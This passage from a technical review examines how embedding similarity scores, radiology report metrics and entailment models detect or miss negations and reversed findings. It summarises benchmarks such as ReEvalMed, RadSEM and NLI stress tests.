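Cao made that comparison sentence by sentence. He took pairs from the STS Benchmark, which rates similarity from 0 to 5, and negated one sentence of each pair with Anschütz and colleagues' program. He checked whether the embedding of the original sentence was closer to that of its negated version or to that of the other sentence in the pair. His eight main models are "universal" embedding models, which their developers trained on many kinds of data for use in many tasks.

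For sentence pairs that people had rated at most 1, the negated version was closer than the paired sentence in 99 percent of cases. For pairs rated from 3 to 4, which are roughly equivalent, it was closer in 52 percent. In a test on near-equivalent pairs, rated from 4 to 5, the universal models placed the paraphrase closer than the negated version in 77.3 percent of cases, compared with 72.6 percent for two older models.

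The universal models may do better here than most of Mahajan and colleagues' models because they were built to compare texts, whereas LLaMA and similar models were built to generate them. The choice of paraphrases also matters, because a lightly reworded sentence is easier to keep close to the original than a thoroughly reworded one.

### Giving more weight to part of the embedding

Cao's remedy starts from the fact that cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each entry of the vectors. Let T be a sentence, P a paraphrase of it and N its negated version. Entry k contributes

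uₖ(T, P) = tₖpₖ / (|t| |p|)

to the cosine of T and P, where t and p are their embeddings, and it contributes uₖ(T, N) to the cosine of T and N in the same way. The difference

vₖ = uₖ(T, P) − uₖ(T, N)

is positive if entry k helps to place the paraphrase closer than the denial. Cao averages vₖ over a set of training examples, divides the averages by the largest one and turns the result, v̄ₖ, into a weight:

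wₖ = exp(a v̄ₖ) / Σᵢ exp(a v̄ᵢ)

Before computing the cosine, the program multiplies each entry of each embedding by that entry's weight. The number a sets the strength of the correction. At a = 0, all entries have the same weight and the cosine is unchanged. At a = 2, the most helpful entry has about 7 times the weight of an entry that makes no difference on average.

The weights raised the universal models' average accuracy in choosing a paraphrase over a denial from 77.3 to 81.9 percent. The correlation of their scores with human similarity ratings fell from 86.6 to 85.7 percent. This drop is small, but the gain is also modest, since the denial still scored higher than the paraphrase in 18 percent of cases.

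Cao also used SemAntoNeg, a benchmark that includes the kind of sentence missing from DEMETR. For each item, a model must pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates that contain negations and antonyms. The model has to recognize that adding a negation and swapping in an antonym can together preserve the meaning. Always choosing the sentence with the fewest "nots" or the most shared words is therefore a poor strategy.

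| Models | Original embeddings | Weights from 200 SemAntoNeg examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two older models | 33.8% | 45.1% |
| Eight universal models | 59.2% | 73.7% |
| Three models built from large language models | 65.1% | 77.0% |

Random guessing would score 33 percent, so the older models, including MPNet, the starting point for NegMPNet, had no useful ability on this task. Size alone did not guarantee a high score. Among the three embedding models built from large language models, one reached 82 percent without any weights, while the other two scored 55 and 59 percent.

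Weights that Cao learned from sentences with a simple added "not" raised the universal models' SemAntoNeg score by only 2.4 points, while weights learned from SemAntoNeg itself raised it by 14.5. The larger gain therefore depended on examples that resembled the test, and it may not carry over to the varied negations in real summaries.

### Training with hedged and negated versions

In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) changed the encoder and used a wider range of negations. They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 a sentence, such as one about a plane flying in the clouds, and asked it to deny the sentence in four ways, using a negated verb ("is not flying"), an absolute word such as "no" or "never", a prefix or suffix, and a word with the opposite meaning ("is grounded"). They also asked for two hedged versions, such as "is reportedly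 flying".

Truong and colleagues removed versions that differed too much from the original wording, which left 31,000 sentences, each with four denied versions and two hedged versions. Each combination of a sentence, one hedged version and one denied version is a training example, and the 248,000 examples make up the HedgeTriple dataset. They fine-tuned MPNet on it with a contrastive loss, which pulls the hedged version's embedding toward the original's and pushes the denied version's away.

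The paper gives an example with the sentence "Global warming is real". These are its cosine similarities with three other sentences before and after the training:

| Sentence | MPNet | HedgeMPNet |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that the warming is a hoax | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| A claim that the evidence for it is too weak | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| An affirmation with the words "no doubt" | 0.78 | 0.85 |

MPNet placed the contradiction closer to the original sentence than the sentence with "no doubt", and HedgeMPNet reversed the order. The "no doubt" sentence contains a negative word but agrees with the original, so in this case at least, HedgeMPNet's sensitivity did not come from treating every "no" as a contradiction.

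HedgeMPNet averaged 54.2 on four negation benchmarks, up from 32.1 for MPNet. The largest gain, from 8.1 to 40.6 percent, was on NevIR, a search test in which each item has two documents and two queries that differ in negation. A model gets credit for an item only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries. Random ranking would score 25 percent, while a model that ignores the negation would score 0 because it ranks the same document first both times.

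NegMPNet scored only 18.1 percent on NevIR. On queries with exclusions such as "apart from", it scored 46.8 percent, compared with 69.3 percent for plain MPNet and 73.1 percent for HedgeMPNet. Truong and colleagues conclude that the variety of negations in the training data matters more than their number. The comparison supports this, although the two training datasets also differ in their use of hedges and how their makers obtained the sentences.

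HedgeMPNet's performance on general tasks fell by nearly the same amount as NegMPNet's. Its retrieval score fell from 43.1 to 35.8 and its clustering score from 43.7 to 36.9, while its average over all 56 general tests fell only from 58.8 to 57.1. A further experiment on a smaller set of tests showed that the loss in retrieval came from the denials. Training on hedges alone left the retrieval score at about 49, while training on denials alone lowered it to 31 and training on both lowered it to 35. These results support Cao's warning about training a general-purpose encoder on negation data and favor his approach of keeping the original embeddings for search.

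Truong and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, to judge whether two sentences have opposite meanings. Its average score on the negation benchmarks rose from 66.9 to 77.2, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.4 to 67.1 percent. Many of the new mistakes were calculation errors in equations that were set up correctly.

HedgeMPNet's training pulls "The drug probably works" toward "The drug works". This is a particular problem for faithfulness checks, because a summary that drops the "probably" overstates its source. A check based on HedgeMPNet might catch more reversals but also let through more of these overstatements.

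### Is the fault in the embedding or in the comparison?

A similarity score could miss a negation because the encoder leaves it out of the vector, or because cosine similarity gives it too little influence. Developers have to retrain the encoder if the vector lacks the information, but if the information is present, a different way of comparing the vectors might be enough.

Cao's results suggest that negation errors arise from how the vectors are compared. His weights improved the choices made with ten encoders without changing the encoders, and weights can only emphasize differences that the vectors already contain.

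Alshehri and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for CLIP, which compares captions with pictures. They split a caption's vector t into a part that the vectors of the object names can account for and a remainder:

t = t_names + t_rest

The score of a picture with vector v is then the sum of v · t_names and v · t_rest. For "no dog", the names term still gives higher scores to pictures of dogs, and it varies so much more from picture to picture than the other term that it determines the ranking. The caption's vector does encode the negation, however. When Alshehri and colleagues ranked pictures only by the direction that "not" adds to an object's name, a picture without the object ranked above a picture with it 70 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for the whole caption.

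Retraining did little to change this. Alshehri and colleagues tested five versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned to handle negation or sentence structure better. In all of them, pictures without the object outscored pictures with it less than 20 percent of the time. Scoring the object's absence as 1 − p, where p is the model's score for its presence, raised the figure to 88.7 percent. This works because a separate step has already identified the excluded object, so the encoder never has to interpret the "no".

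For "neither A nor B" queries, however, the remainder vector t_rest was itself wrong. It ranked pictures correctly only 17 percent of the time, far below chance, so giving it more influence could not help. The cause of the error can therefore differ between kinds of negation within the same model.

Kuan and Lee (2026), in *The Sound of Absence*, attribute negation errors to the representation. They studied models that match written queries with sound recordings, and extended existing captions by stating that a particular sound was absent, as in "A dog barking while rain is falling, with no human speech". To find absent sounds, they used one language model to suggest plausible ones and another to check the recording for them. A human annotator agreed with 445 of 460 of these judgments.

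The added phrase is true of the right recording, so it should not make that recording harder to find. But on AudioCaps, a collection of captioned recordings, the share of queries that returned the right recording first fell from 34.1 to 26.1 percent, averaged over eight models. On a second collection, Clotho, it fell from 16.1 to 14.4 percent. Some of the drop could come from the longer query rather than the negation. A multiple-choice test targets negation more specifically, because its wrong options affirm or deny the wrong sounds. When the right answer was a denial, the models scored far below chance.

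Kuan and Lee tried a correction that needs no training. They subtracted 0.2 times the excluded sound's vector from the query's vector. This helped in the multiple-choice test but made little difference to retrieval, which they take as a sign of a basic flaw in how the models arrange their vectors.

That inference is weaker than the evidence from CLIP. For a fixed query, subtracting the vector of "human speech" ranks recordings exactly as subtracting a fifth of each recording's score for human speech would, so the correction could equally be described as a change to the comparison. The correction is also given the excluded sound and doesn't look for a trace of the "no" in the query's vector, so its failure doesn't show that the trace is missing. Kuan and Lee's retrieval results show that the models handle negation badly, but they don't show why.

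Cao's experiments, which compare two texts, are the closest to a faithfulness check, and they suggest that both explanations are partly right. Better weights fixed some of the errors, but the universal models were still wrong about a quarter of the time, even after training on SemAntoNeg examples.

### Similarity thresholds for detecting hallucinations

Some developers use embedding similarity to decide whether an answer agrees with a reference or source, and reject the answer as a hallucination if the cosine is too low. One of Cao's examples shows how this check can fail when an answer negates the reference, which here is the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". A paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", had a human similarity rating of 0.96 out of 1. Across nine embedding models, the paraphrase had cosines from 0.82 to 0.95 with the reference, while the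 negated headline had cosines from 0.93 to 0.97.

With a threshold of 0.9, which Valjakka and colleagues found in one study, all nine models would accept the negated headline and six would reject the paraphrase. No other threshold would accept the paraphrase and reject the negated headline, because eight of the models scored the negated headline higher and the ninth gave both the same score.

A model can score every paraphrase above the matching denial and still require a different threshold for each sentence to separate the two. Cao's 77 percent is the share of pairs that a model ordered correctly, so it is an upper limit on the share that a single threshold could separate.

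A detector that accepts most polarity flips can still do well on a general hallucination test, because many false answers also change the subject, which is easier to detect. In DEMETR, BLEURT-20 had a sensitivity ratio of 0.81 for an unrelated translation, more than five times its ratio for a negation. A single overall accuracy for both kinds of error can hide the missed flips, so a test needs to report results for polarity flips separately, alongside results for correct paraphrases.

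## Radiology report metrics tested on reversed findings

Radiology reports are a demanding test of automated checks because they consist largely of short statements that a finding is present or absent. *RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) breaks one chest X-ray report into 21 such statements. Fifteen describe normal findings, such as "Left pulmonary hilum is not enlarged", and six describe abnormal ones, such as "Spine has mild scoliosis". Adding or removing one negative word can reverse the meaning of any of them.

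Radiologists report normal findings because ruling out a condition affects treatment. *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient with heart failure whose report changes from "no pneumothoraces" to "right pneumothorax" (air between the right lung and the chest wall). The false finding could lead doctors to insert a chest tube and delay treatment for the heart failure. The opposite reversal would hide a condition that may need urgent treatment.

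### Reversed and paraphrased spine reports

In *Beyond Fluency*, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) compared how reversed findings and harmless edits affect metric scores for reports on MRI scans of the lower spine. They used fixed rules to edit reference reports and scored each edited report against its original. They rescaled each metric so that an identical report scores 100 and a same-length report of random words scores 0.

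Raw BERTScores are hard to interpret. MAIRA-2, a model built mainly for chest X-rays, began its report on one spine scan by describing clear lungs. Its raw BERTScore still averaged 89.7 on the collection that included this scan, compared with 91.6 for the best model.

| Edit | Example | BERTScore | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed negation | "no evidence of" becomes "evidence of" | −6.6% | not given |
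| Wrong location | "L1-L2" becomes "L2-L3" | −5.3% | not given |
| Paraphrase | "mild" becomes "slight" | −6.6% | −14.2% |
| Added boilerplate or repeated text | The whole report appears twice | −11.5% | −12.6% |

Reversing findings lowered BERTScore by the same amount, on average, as replacing words with synonyms. A threshold strict enough to reject the typical reversal would therefore also reject many paraphrases. Palau and colleagues do not report a BLEU figure for reversals, so their experiment does not show whether BLEU has the same problem.

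The two BERTScore drops are equal partly by coincidence, because they depend on how many words each rule changed. The negation rules remove or replace negative words, so they don't change reports that have none. The sample report that Palau and colleagues print, for example, lists bulging discs and contains no negative words. If the average includes unchanged reports, the drop for reversed reports is larger than 6.6 percent. However, reports with several negations had several findings reversed at once. The boilerplate edits are not all harmless, because one adds "No additional significant abnormalities are identified", a new claim about the patient.

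All the substitutions that Palau and colleagues list turn a denied finding into an affirmed one, so their experiment tests how metrics handle invented disease. Missed disease may be the more common error. When asked which discs had a given problem, the models in their study found only 2 to 34 percent of the affected discs but correctly cleared 74 to 83 percent of the healthy ones. *RadSight* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also describes models that overlook abnormalities and write overly normal reports.

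### ReEvalMed and its negation pairs

A useful metric has to separate changes that matter to a doctor from those that do not. Li and colleagues built ReEvalMed to test this with 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports. They had the language model DeepSeek-R1 rewrite real reports, changing one of 12 aspects at a time, such as location, severity or negation. Clinicians reviewed every pair. The change is clinically significant in half of the pairs, which should score low, and insignificant in the rest, which should score high.

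Negation accounts for 20 pairs, ten with significant changes and ten with insignificant ones. In one significant change, "No evidence of pneumothorax" becomes "Pneumothorax is present". In one insignificant change, "No pleural effusion is seen" becomes "There is no definite pleural effusion" (a pleural effusion is fluid around the lung).

Li and colleagues tested general metrics alongside several made for medicine. CheXbert labels each of 14 chest conditions as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned, and compares the labels of the two reports. RadGraph compares the medical terms in the reports and the relations between them, and GREEN uses a language model to find and explain errors. AlignScore is a general entailment-based metric. These are the average scores for the negation pairs, out of 100:

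| Metric | Significant change | Insignificant change |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 97.7 | 88.9 |
| RaTEScore | 91.7 | 64.6 |
| METEOR | 90.6 | 49.2 |
| RadGraph | 89.2 | 39.1 |
| ROUGE-L | 88.7 | 46.6 |
| BLEU | 83.0 | 24.9 |
| GREEN | 80.6 | 82.5 |
| AlignScore | 79.2 | 61.1 |
| CheXbert | 69.2 | 83.8 |

Seven of the nine metrics scored the harmful changes higher than the harmless ones. Only CheXbert and GREEN scored the harmless changes higher, and GREEN's margin was about two points.

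These results look worse than they are, because the two columns come from texts of different lengths. Li and colleagues kept much of the surrounding report in the significant pairs, to make the error the main difference. In the insignificant pairs, they often kept only the modified part, so that shared context would not inflate the scores. But a small edit lowers an overlap score far more in a short text than in a long one. This design therefore raises the first column and lowers the second, and would tend to produce the wrong order even in a metric that responded equally to both kinds of change.

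Comparisons within the first column avoid most of this problem. CheXbert reacted most strongly to significant negation changes, as expected of a metric that records whether each condition is present or absent. It does not record location, and its average score was 99.9 when a rewrite put a finding in the wrong place. But with only ten pairs per column, one or two unusual reports could change the ranking of metrics with similar scores.

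The example of a harmless change keeps the word "no", so it does not test a rewording that adds a negation without changing the meaning, such as "The heart size is normal" becoming "The heart is not enlarged".

### Language models as report evaluators

In *Beyond Scalar Scores*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same 400 pairs to test whether evaluators flagged or accepted each change, instead of how they scored it. They measured the percentage of significant changes each evaluator flagged and the percentage of insignificant ones it accepted. For metrics that produce a score, they chose the threshold that maximized the lower of these two percentages. They also prompted language models to list the differences between two reports and label each as critical, significant or insignificant. The table shows some of their results for all 12 aspects combined.

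| Evaluator | Significant changes flagged | Insignificant changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| RaTEScore | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| CheXbert | 47.0% | 49.0% |
| GREEN | 53.5% | 41.5% |
| CRIMSON | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5% | 8.0% |

BERTScore was right 24 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. A likely reason is that the two halves of ReEvalMed differ in context, which favors metrics that score short, dissimilar texts as correct.

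Most of the language models, by contrast, caught nearly all the significant changes but also rejected many harmless ones. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, flagged almost everything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only prompted model that did well on both kinds of change. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at distinguishing the two.

Asking models to list the differences and then judge each one separately did not reliably help. It raised GPT-5.1's acceptance of harmless changes from 42.5 to 69.5 percent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 84 to 51 percent. Training worked better. Lu and colleagues trained the smallest version of Google's medical model MedGemma on 4,000 synthetic report pairs, which raised its detection of significant changes from 49 to 75.5 percent and its acceptance of harmless ones from 9 to 80 percent. By comparison, CRIMSON, another version of MedGemma,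 was trained on 140,000 report pairs with severity labels from GPT-5.

The scoring rule may overstate false alarms. Lu and colleagues count a harmless pair as accepted only if the evaluator lists at least one difference and labels every difference insignificant. An evaluator that reasonably found nothing worth listing would get no credit.

Only one pair in 20 tests negation, so these percentages are also a poor measure of how well the models handle it. Lu and colleagues do not give each model's accuracy on negation, but they report that the evaluators recognized changes in negation, location and severity more often than changes in terminology or type of scan. This suggests that reversals are among the easier errors for language models to find, but it does not show how often the models reject a harmless rewording of a negative finding.

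### How RaTEScore and RadSEM handle polarity

Some newer metrics account for negation when comparing reports. RaTEScore, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, extracts medical entities such as body parts and abnormalities from both reports and computes an embedding for each, so that synonyms can match. It gives more weight to diagnoses and applies a penalty if one report affirms what the other denies. A reversed finding therefore earns less credit than a correct one, but it can still earn some because the penalty lowers the similarity without ruling out a match.

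RadSEM rules out the match altogether. First, the language model GPT-5 rewrites both reports as "atomic finding sentences", each stating one finding at one site. For example, it splits "No enlargement or increased density is observed in both pulmonary hila" into four sentences, two for each lung. (The hila are where airways and blood vessels enter the lungs.) Each sentence has its own negation, which makes it explicit what the "no" applies to.

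In the second step, GPT-5 pairs sentences from the two reports only if both could be true of the same patient at the same time. "Effusion" and "no effusion" cannot form a pair, however similar their wording. A pair gets less than full credit if one sentence is vaguer than the other or leaves out details.

A fixed program then computes a score for abnormal findings and another for normal ones:

F1 = 2M / (2M + U_ref + U_gen)

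M is the total credit from matched pairs, and U_ref and U_gen are the numbers of unmatched sentences in the reference and generated reports. The final score is 0.9 times the abnormal F1 plus 0.1 times the normal F1. If the two reports contain only one of these classes, that class gets all the weight.

Yang and colleagues work through a version of the 21-statement chest report that wrongly denies two findings, a curved spine and a prominent aorta. Four of the six abnormal findings in the reference match, so the abnormal F1 is 8/10, or 0.80. All 15 normal statements match, but the two false denials in the generated report have no match, so the normal F1 is 30/32, or 0.94. The final score is 0.81, and both errors appear in the list of unmatched sentences.

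A single reversal can lower the score much more in a report on a healthy patient. Suppose the reference contains 15 normal statements and the generated report reverses one. The invented finding is the only abnormal sentence in either report, so the abnormal F1 is 0. The normal F1 is 28/29, and the final score is just under 0.10. RadSEM would give the same score whether the invented finding was a collapsed lung or a slightly curved spine, because it counts every unmatched abnormal sentence equally.

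The ban on contradictory pairs is an instruction to GPT-5, so it works only when GPT-5 detects the contradiction. Yang and colleagues tested this with 599 sentences from a dataset published by the RaTEScore developers. Each sentence has one rewrite that keeps its meaning and one that reverses it, and a metric succeeds if it scores the first rewrite higher. Both rewrites are scored against the same reference sentence, so this comparison is fairer than one between the two halves of ReEvalMed.

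They also built a larger test from 2,448 real reports. Each report has five versions: a harmless rewording, three versions that turn one, two or all of its abnormal findings into normal ones, and one that inverts every statement. The last column of the table shows how often each metric scored all five in the right order.

| Metric | Prefers the rewrite with the same meaning | Orders all five versions correctly |
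|---|---|---|
| RadSEM | 99.7% | 81.9% |
| GREEN | 98.0% | 5.3% |
| RaTEScore | 62.4% | 22.4% |
| BLEU-1 | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| ROUGE-1 | 44.7% | 3.9% |

RaTEScore's penalty helped only a little on single sentences, where the metric beat BLEU-1 by six points. GREEN was almost perfect on single sentences, but on full reports it scored the harmless rewording above the version with one reversed finding in only 54 percent of cases, compared with 70 percent for RaTEScore and 95 percent for RadSEM. A tie counts as a failure in this test, so GREEN's result does not mean that it ranked the versions at random. It may have scored both versions the same in many cases.

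In 65 percent of cases, BLEU-1 scored the version with every statement inverted higher than the version with all abnormalities removed. Inverting the normal statements reintroduces words for disease, some of which also occur in the reference, so word overlap rises as the report gets worse.

The five-version test favors RadSEM because Yang and colleagues built it with RadSEM's own rules for splitting reports, and used GPT-5 both to write the versions and to score them. The sentence test is more independent, but they removed 248 of the original 847 items because the rewrite had failed or the sentence did not describe findings. These exclusions are reasonable but could have removed some of the harder cases.

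### Agreement with radiologists

Yang and colleagues do not report how closely RadSEM's scores agree with radiologists' ratings. They argue that such ratings depend on the instructions and on how each radiologist weighs different errors, and propose showing radiologists the matched and unmatched sentences instead. This would help check whether GPT-5 reads the negations correctly, but radiologists have not yet reviewed the sentences systematically. RaTEScore's result of 35.5 percent on ReEvalMed comes from a comparison with clinicians' judgments, but the uneven context in that benchmark makes it a poor measure of agreement.

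Radiologists also disagree about how many errors a report contains. Li and colleagues examined ReXVal, a dataset in which six radiologists counted the errors in machine-selected reports. For clinically significant false findings, the average correlation between two radiologists' counts ranged from 0.32 to 0.55, depending on how the reports were selected. For significant omissions, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.45. A metric's modest correlation with these counts could therefore reflect noise in the counts as well as faults in the metric. Radiologists probably disagree less about a plain reversal, such as "no pneumothorax" becoming "pneumothorax", but ReXVal doesn't count reversals separately from other false findings and omissions.

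### Planted errors and narrow sources

Almost all the errors in these tests are planted, by fixed rules in the spine experiment and by language models in the others. Researchers therefore know the right answer, but planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. A typical planted reversal contradicts one clear sentence in the reference. A model writing a report may instead omit the finding, hedge it, or deny it in one sentence and imply it in another.

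The reports also come from few places. ReEvalMed's chest X-ray reports come from a large academic medical center in the United States, and RadSEM's five-version test uses reports from a single hospital, translated into English. Phrasing differs between hospitals, and translation may make negations more uniform.

Lu and colleagues also tested 50 pairs from Open-i, a second collection of chest X-ray reports. Qwen3-8B accepted 76 percent of the harmless changes there, compared with 8 percent on ReEvalMed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no errors. Lu and colleagues suggest that Open-i was easier because its reports are simpler and have shorter sentences. The test was small, but a difference this large means that a false-alarm rate measured on one hospital's reports may not hold for another's.

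## Training-data audits and challenge sets for entailment-based checkers

An entailment model should handle polarity flips better than a similarity score, because contradiction is one of its labels, but whether it does depends largely on the sentence pairs in its training data.

### From sentence labels to a faithfulness score

Entailment models are mostly trained on pairs of single sentences, but a faithfulness check compares a whole summary with a source that may be many pages long. The usual solution is to split the summary into sentences or smaller claims, compare each one with parts of the source, and combine the results. *Divide-Prompt-Refine* (2026) describes how three common checkers do this. SummaC computes an entailment probability for each pair of source and summary sentences, and one version combines these into a score with a small trained layer. AlignScore splits the source into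 overlapping chunks of about 350 tokens, takes each summary sentence's highest score across the chunks, and averages these scores. MiniCheck labels each sentence as supported or unsupported.

For long sources, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, add a search step. They use embeddings to find the K source passages most similar to a summary sentence s, and then compute

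score(s) = max [ M(s, d₁), ..., M(s, d_K) ]

where M is the checker and d₁ to d_K are the passages. The summary's score is the average over its sentences. In the search step, it helps that embeddings respond mainly to topic, because a reversed sentence will still lead to the passage it contradicts.

Taking the maximum score across source passages and averaging across summary sentences can both hide a polarity flip. A reversed sentence gets a high score if the model wrongly finds support in just one passage, which is more likely with a longer source. Even if the model catches the flip, the average may not show it, since nine sentences scoring 0.95 and a reversed one scoring 0.05 still give the summary 0.86. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, observed a similar effect when they added an irrelevant but correct source sentence to faulty summaries.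 For most of the checkers they tested, this often raised the score at least as much as correcting the error did.

A checker that uses only the entailment probability, as SummaC does, treats "contradiction" and "neutral" alike. Some of an entailment model's mistakes therefore matter more than others:

| Correct label | Model's label | Result in a faithfulness check |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction or neutral | Entailment | False pass |
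| Entailment | Contradiction or neutral | False alarm |
| Contradiction | Neutral (or the reverse) | No error |

### Negative words as a clue to the label

Two large datasets shaped most entailment models: SNLI, with about 570,000 sentence pairs based on photo captions, and MultiNLI, with about 430,000 pairs from ten genres. For both, crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false.

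Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, suspected that the workers' habits revealed the labels. They trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it chose the correct label for 67.0 percent of SNLI pairs and 53.9 percent of MultiNLI pairs. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3 and 35.4 percent, respectively.

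Negation was one of the clues that a hypothesis was a contradiction, because denying something is an easy way to write a false sentence. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". In MultiNLI, 7.6 percent of the hypotheses labeled as contradictions contain "no" and 5.0 percent contain "never". If "no" occurred in only 2 percent of the hypotheses with each of the other two labels, a hypothesis with "no" would be a contradiction 66 percent of the time (7.6 out of 11.6), twice the rate for hypotheses in general. But most contradictions contain neither word, so negation accounts for only part of the classifier's success. In SNLI, "sleeping" and "cat" were also signs of contradiction, since they conflict with most captions about active people and dogs.

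Two years later, in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) counted the sentences that contain negations. Negations appeared in 1.2 percent of the sentences in SNLI and 7.2 percent of those in RTE, an older collection of 5,767 pairs labeled only "entailment" or "no entailment". In general English, the share ranged from 9 percent on Wikipedia to 30 percent in written conversations. MultiNLI was within that range at 22.6 percent, so a shortage of negations cannot explain the mistakes of models trained on it.

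Hossain and colleagues also took 100 pairs with a negation from each dataset and asked whether the correct label would change if the negation were ignored. It would stay the same in 76 percent of the RTE pairs, 48 percent of the SNLI pairs and 52 percent of the MultiNLI pairs. For example, one SNLI premise describes a man "with no shirt on" who performs with a baton. It entails that he is doing things with a baton, whether or not he wears a shirt. The share of negations that a model could ignore varied greatly with the label:

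| Correct label | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 38% | 78% |
| Contradiction | 24% | 24% |
| Neutral | 93% | 83% |

The two audits suggest how a model could learn to react to the word "not" without working out its scope. Since negative words in the hypothesis often accompany contradictions, a model can reduce its training errors by treating each one as evidence of a contradiction. To stop relying on this cue, it would need many training pairs in which the label depends on what the negation applies to. In MultiNLI, most negations in entailment and neutral pairs don't affect the label, so a model can often label these pairs correctly from the other words.

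Other experiments support this account. BERT, a language model from Google, reportedly failed on two test sets of negation and similar inferences when trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI. It succeeded after further training on examples like those in the tests, so the model was capable of the task.

Adding counterexamples to the training data helps only partly. In *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, Zhou and Bansal (2020) repeated MultiNLI pairs whose hypothesis contained a typical contradiction word but whose label was not contradiction. Adding up to 50,000 of these reduced the bias without removing it. Deleting the misleading pairs can create the opposite bias. Gururangan and colleagues point out that a model trained on a dataset without any contradictions that contain "no" would learn that "no" rules out contradiction.

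### Adding an irrelevant "not"

*Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) examined a sample of errors by a leading MultiNLI model and attributed 13 percent to negative words that the model took as a sign of contradiction. In one example, the premise was that enthusiasm for the Broadway production of *The Lion King* was dwindling, and the hypothesis was that the show "is no longer enthusiastically attended". The model labeled this entailment a contradiction, which would be a false alarm in a faithfulness check. Another 5 percent of the errors involved opposites without a negative word. For example, the model inferred from "Have her show it" that Thorn told her to hide it, which would be a false pass.

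To test the first weakness on a large scale, Naik and colleagues added "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in the MultiNLI development set. Because the phrase is always true, adding it does not change whether the premise supports the hypothesis, so the correct labels stay the same. In a separate test of word overlap, they added "and true is true", which also serves as a control because it contains no negation. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, later ran the same tests on BERT and two newer language models, XLNet and RoBERTa. The table shows the accuracy of these three models and two older ones, BiLSTM and stacked BiLSTM.

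| Model | Original | With "and true is true" | With "and false is not true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 70.2% | 57.0% | 51.4% |
| Stacked BiLSTM | 74.2% | 47.2% | 39.5% |
| BERT | 86.0% | 61.2% | 57.3% |
| XLNet | 89.2% | 71.0% | 60.0% |
| RoBERTa | 90.0% | 64.3% | 59.0% |

Most of the drop in the last column also occurs with the control phrase, so confusion over "not" could explain only a small part of it. RoBERTa loses 26 points when the added phrase has no negation and 31 when it has one. For all five models, the difference between the two drops is only 4 to 11 points.

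The kinds of errors also don't fit the idea that "not" triggers the contradiction label. Aspillaga and colleagues found that 93 percent of BERT's errors on the negation test were entailments labeled neutral, and XLNet's errors were similar. For RoBERTa, 85 percent were neutral pairs labeled entailment. In a faithfulness check, the same phrase would therefore cause mainly false alarms with BERT and false passes with RoBERTa. The patterns were much the same with "and true is true". The test shows that a meaningless addition to the hypothesis disrupts these models, but it provides little evidence of how they interpret a negation that changes the meaning.

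A second test covers reversals without "not". Naik and colleagues replaced a word with its opposite, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story", and counted how often a model labeled the pair a contradiction. The 2018 models did so for 6 to 36 percent of the pairs in the main set, and the three newer ones for 64 to 75 percent. People agreed that the result was a contradiction in only 86 of 100 sampled pairs, so a perfect score would not be realistic.

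### Negating the main verb

Hossain and colleagues objected that a model could pass the phrase test simply by ignoring the negation. They built a test in which the negation usually matters. From each of the three datasets, they took 500 pairs and negated the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both. This gave 1,500 new pairs per dataset, which people then labeled by hand. Two of the original pairs show why counting negations is not enough:

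| Negated sentence | "The lot ... had been vacant" / "The lot had been vacant" | "Two people are working on computers" / "Two people are near the computers" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Entailment | Entailment |
| Premise | Contradiction | Neutral |
| Hypothesis | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Both | Entailment | Neutral |

People who are not working on computers may or may not be near them, so negating the second premise removes the support for the hypothesis without contradicting it.

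Hossain and colleagues trained RoBERTa, XLNet and BERT on each original dataset and tested them on the new pairs. These are RoBERTa's results, which were the best or close to it:

| Dataset | Original pairs | Original pairs with a negation | New negated pairs | Always choosing the most common label (new pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 75.8% | 78.1% | 62.5% | 78.9% |
| SNLI | 91.6% | 91.7% | 51.9% | 56.5% |
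| MultiNLI | 87.9% | 88.0% | 66.7% | 39.3% |

The original tests did not reveal this weakness, because RoBERTa did as well on their negated pairs as on the rest. On the new RTE and SNLI pairs, it did worse than it would have by always giving the same answer.

RTE has the same two outcomes as a faithfulness check, so its results allow a rough estimate of false passes. When only the hypothesis was negated, RoBERTa had 51.4 percent accuracy, misclassifying 243 of 500 pairs. Only 45 of the 500 pairs were entailments, so at most 45 errors can be false alarms. At least 198 must be false passes, or 43 percent of the 455 hypotheses that the premise did not support. The same calculation gives at least 51 percent for XLNet and 57 percent for BERT.

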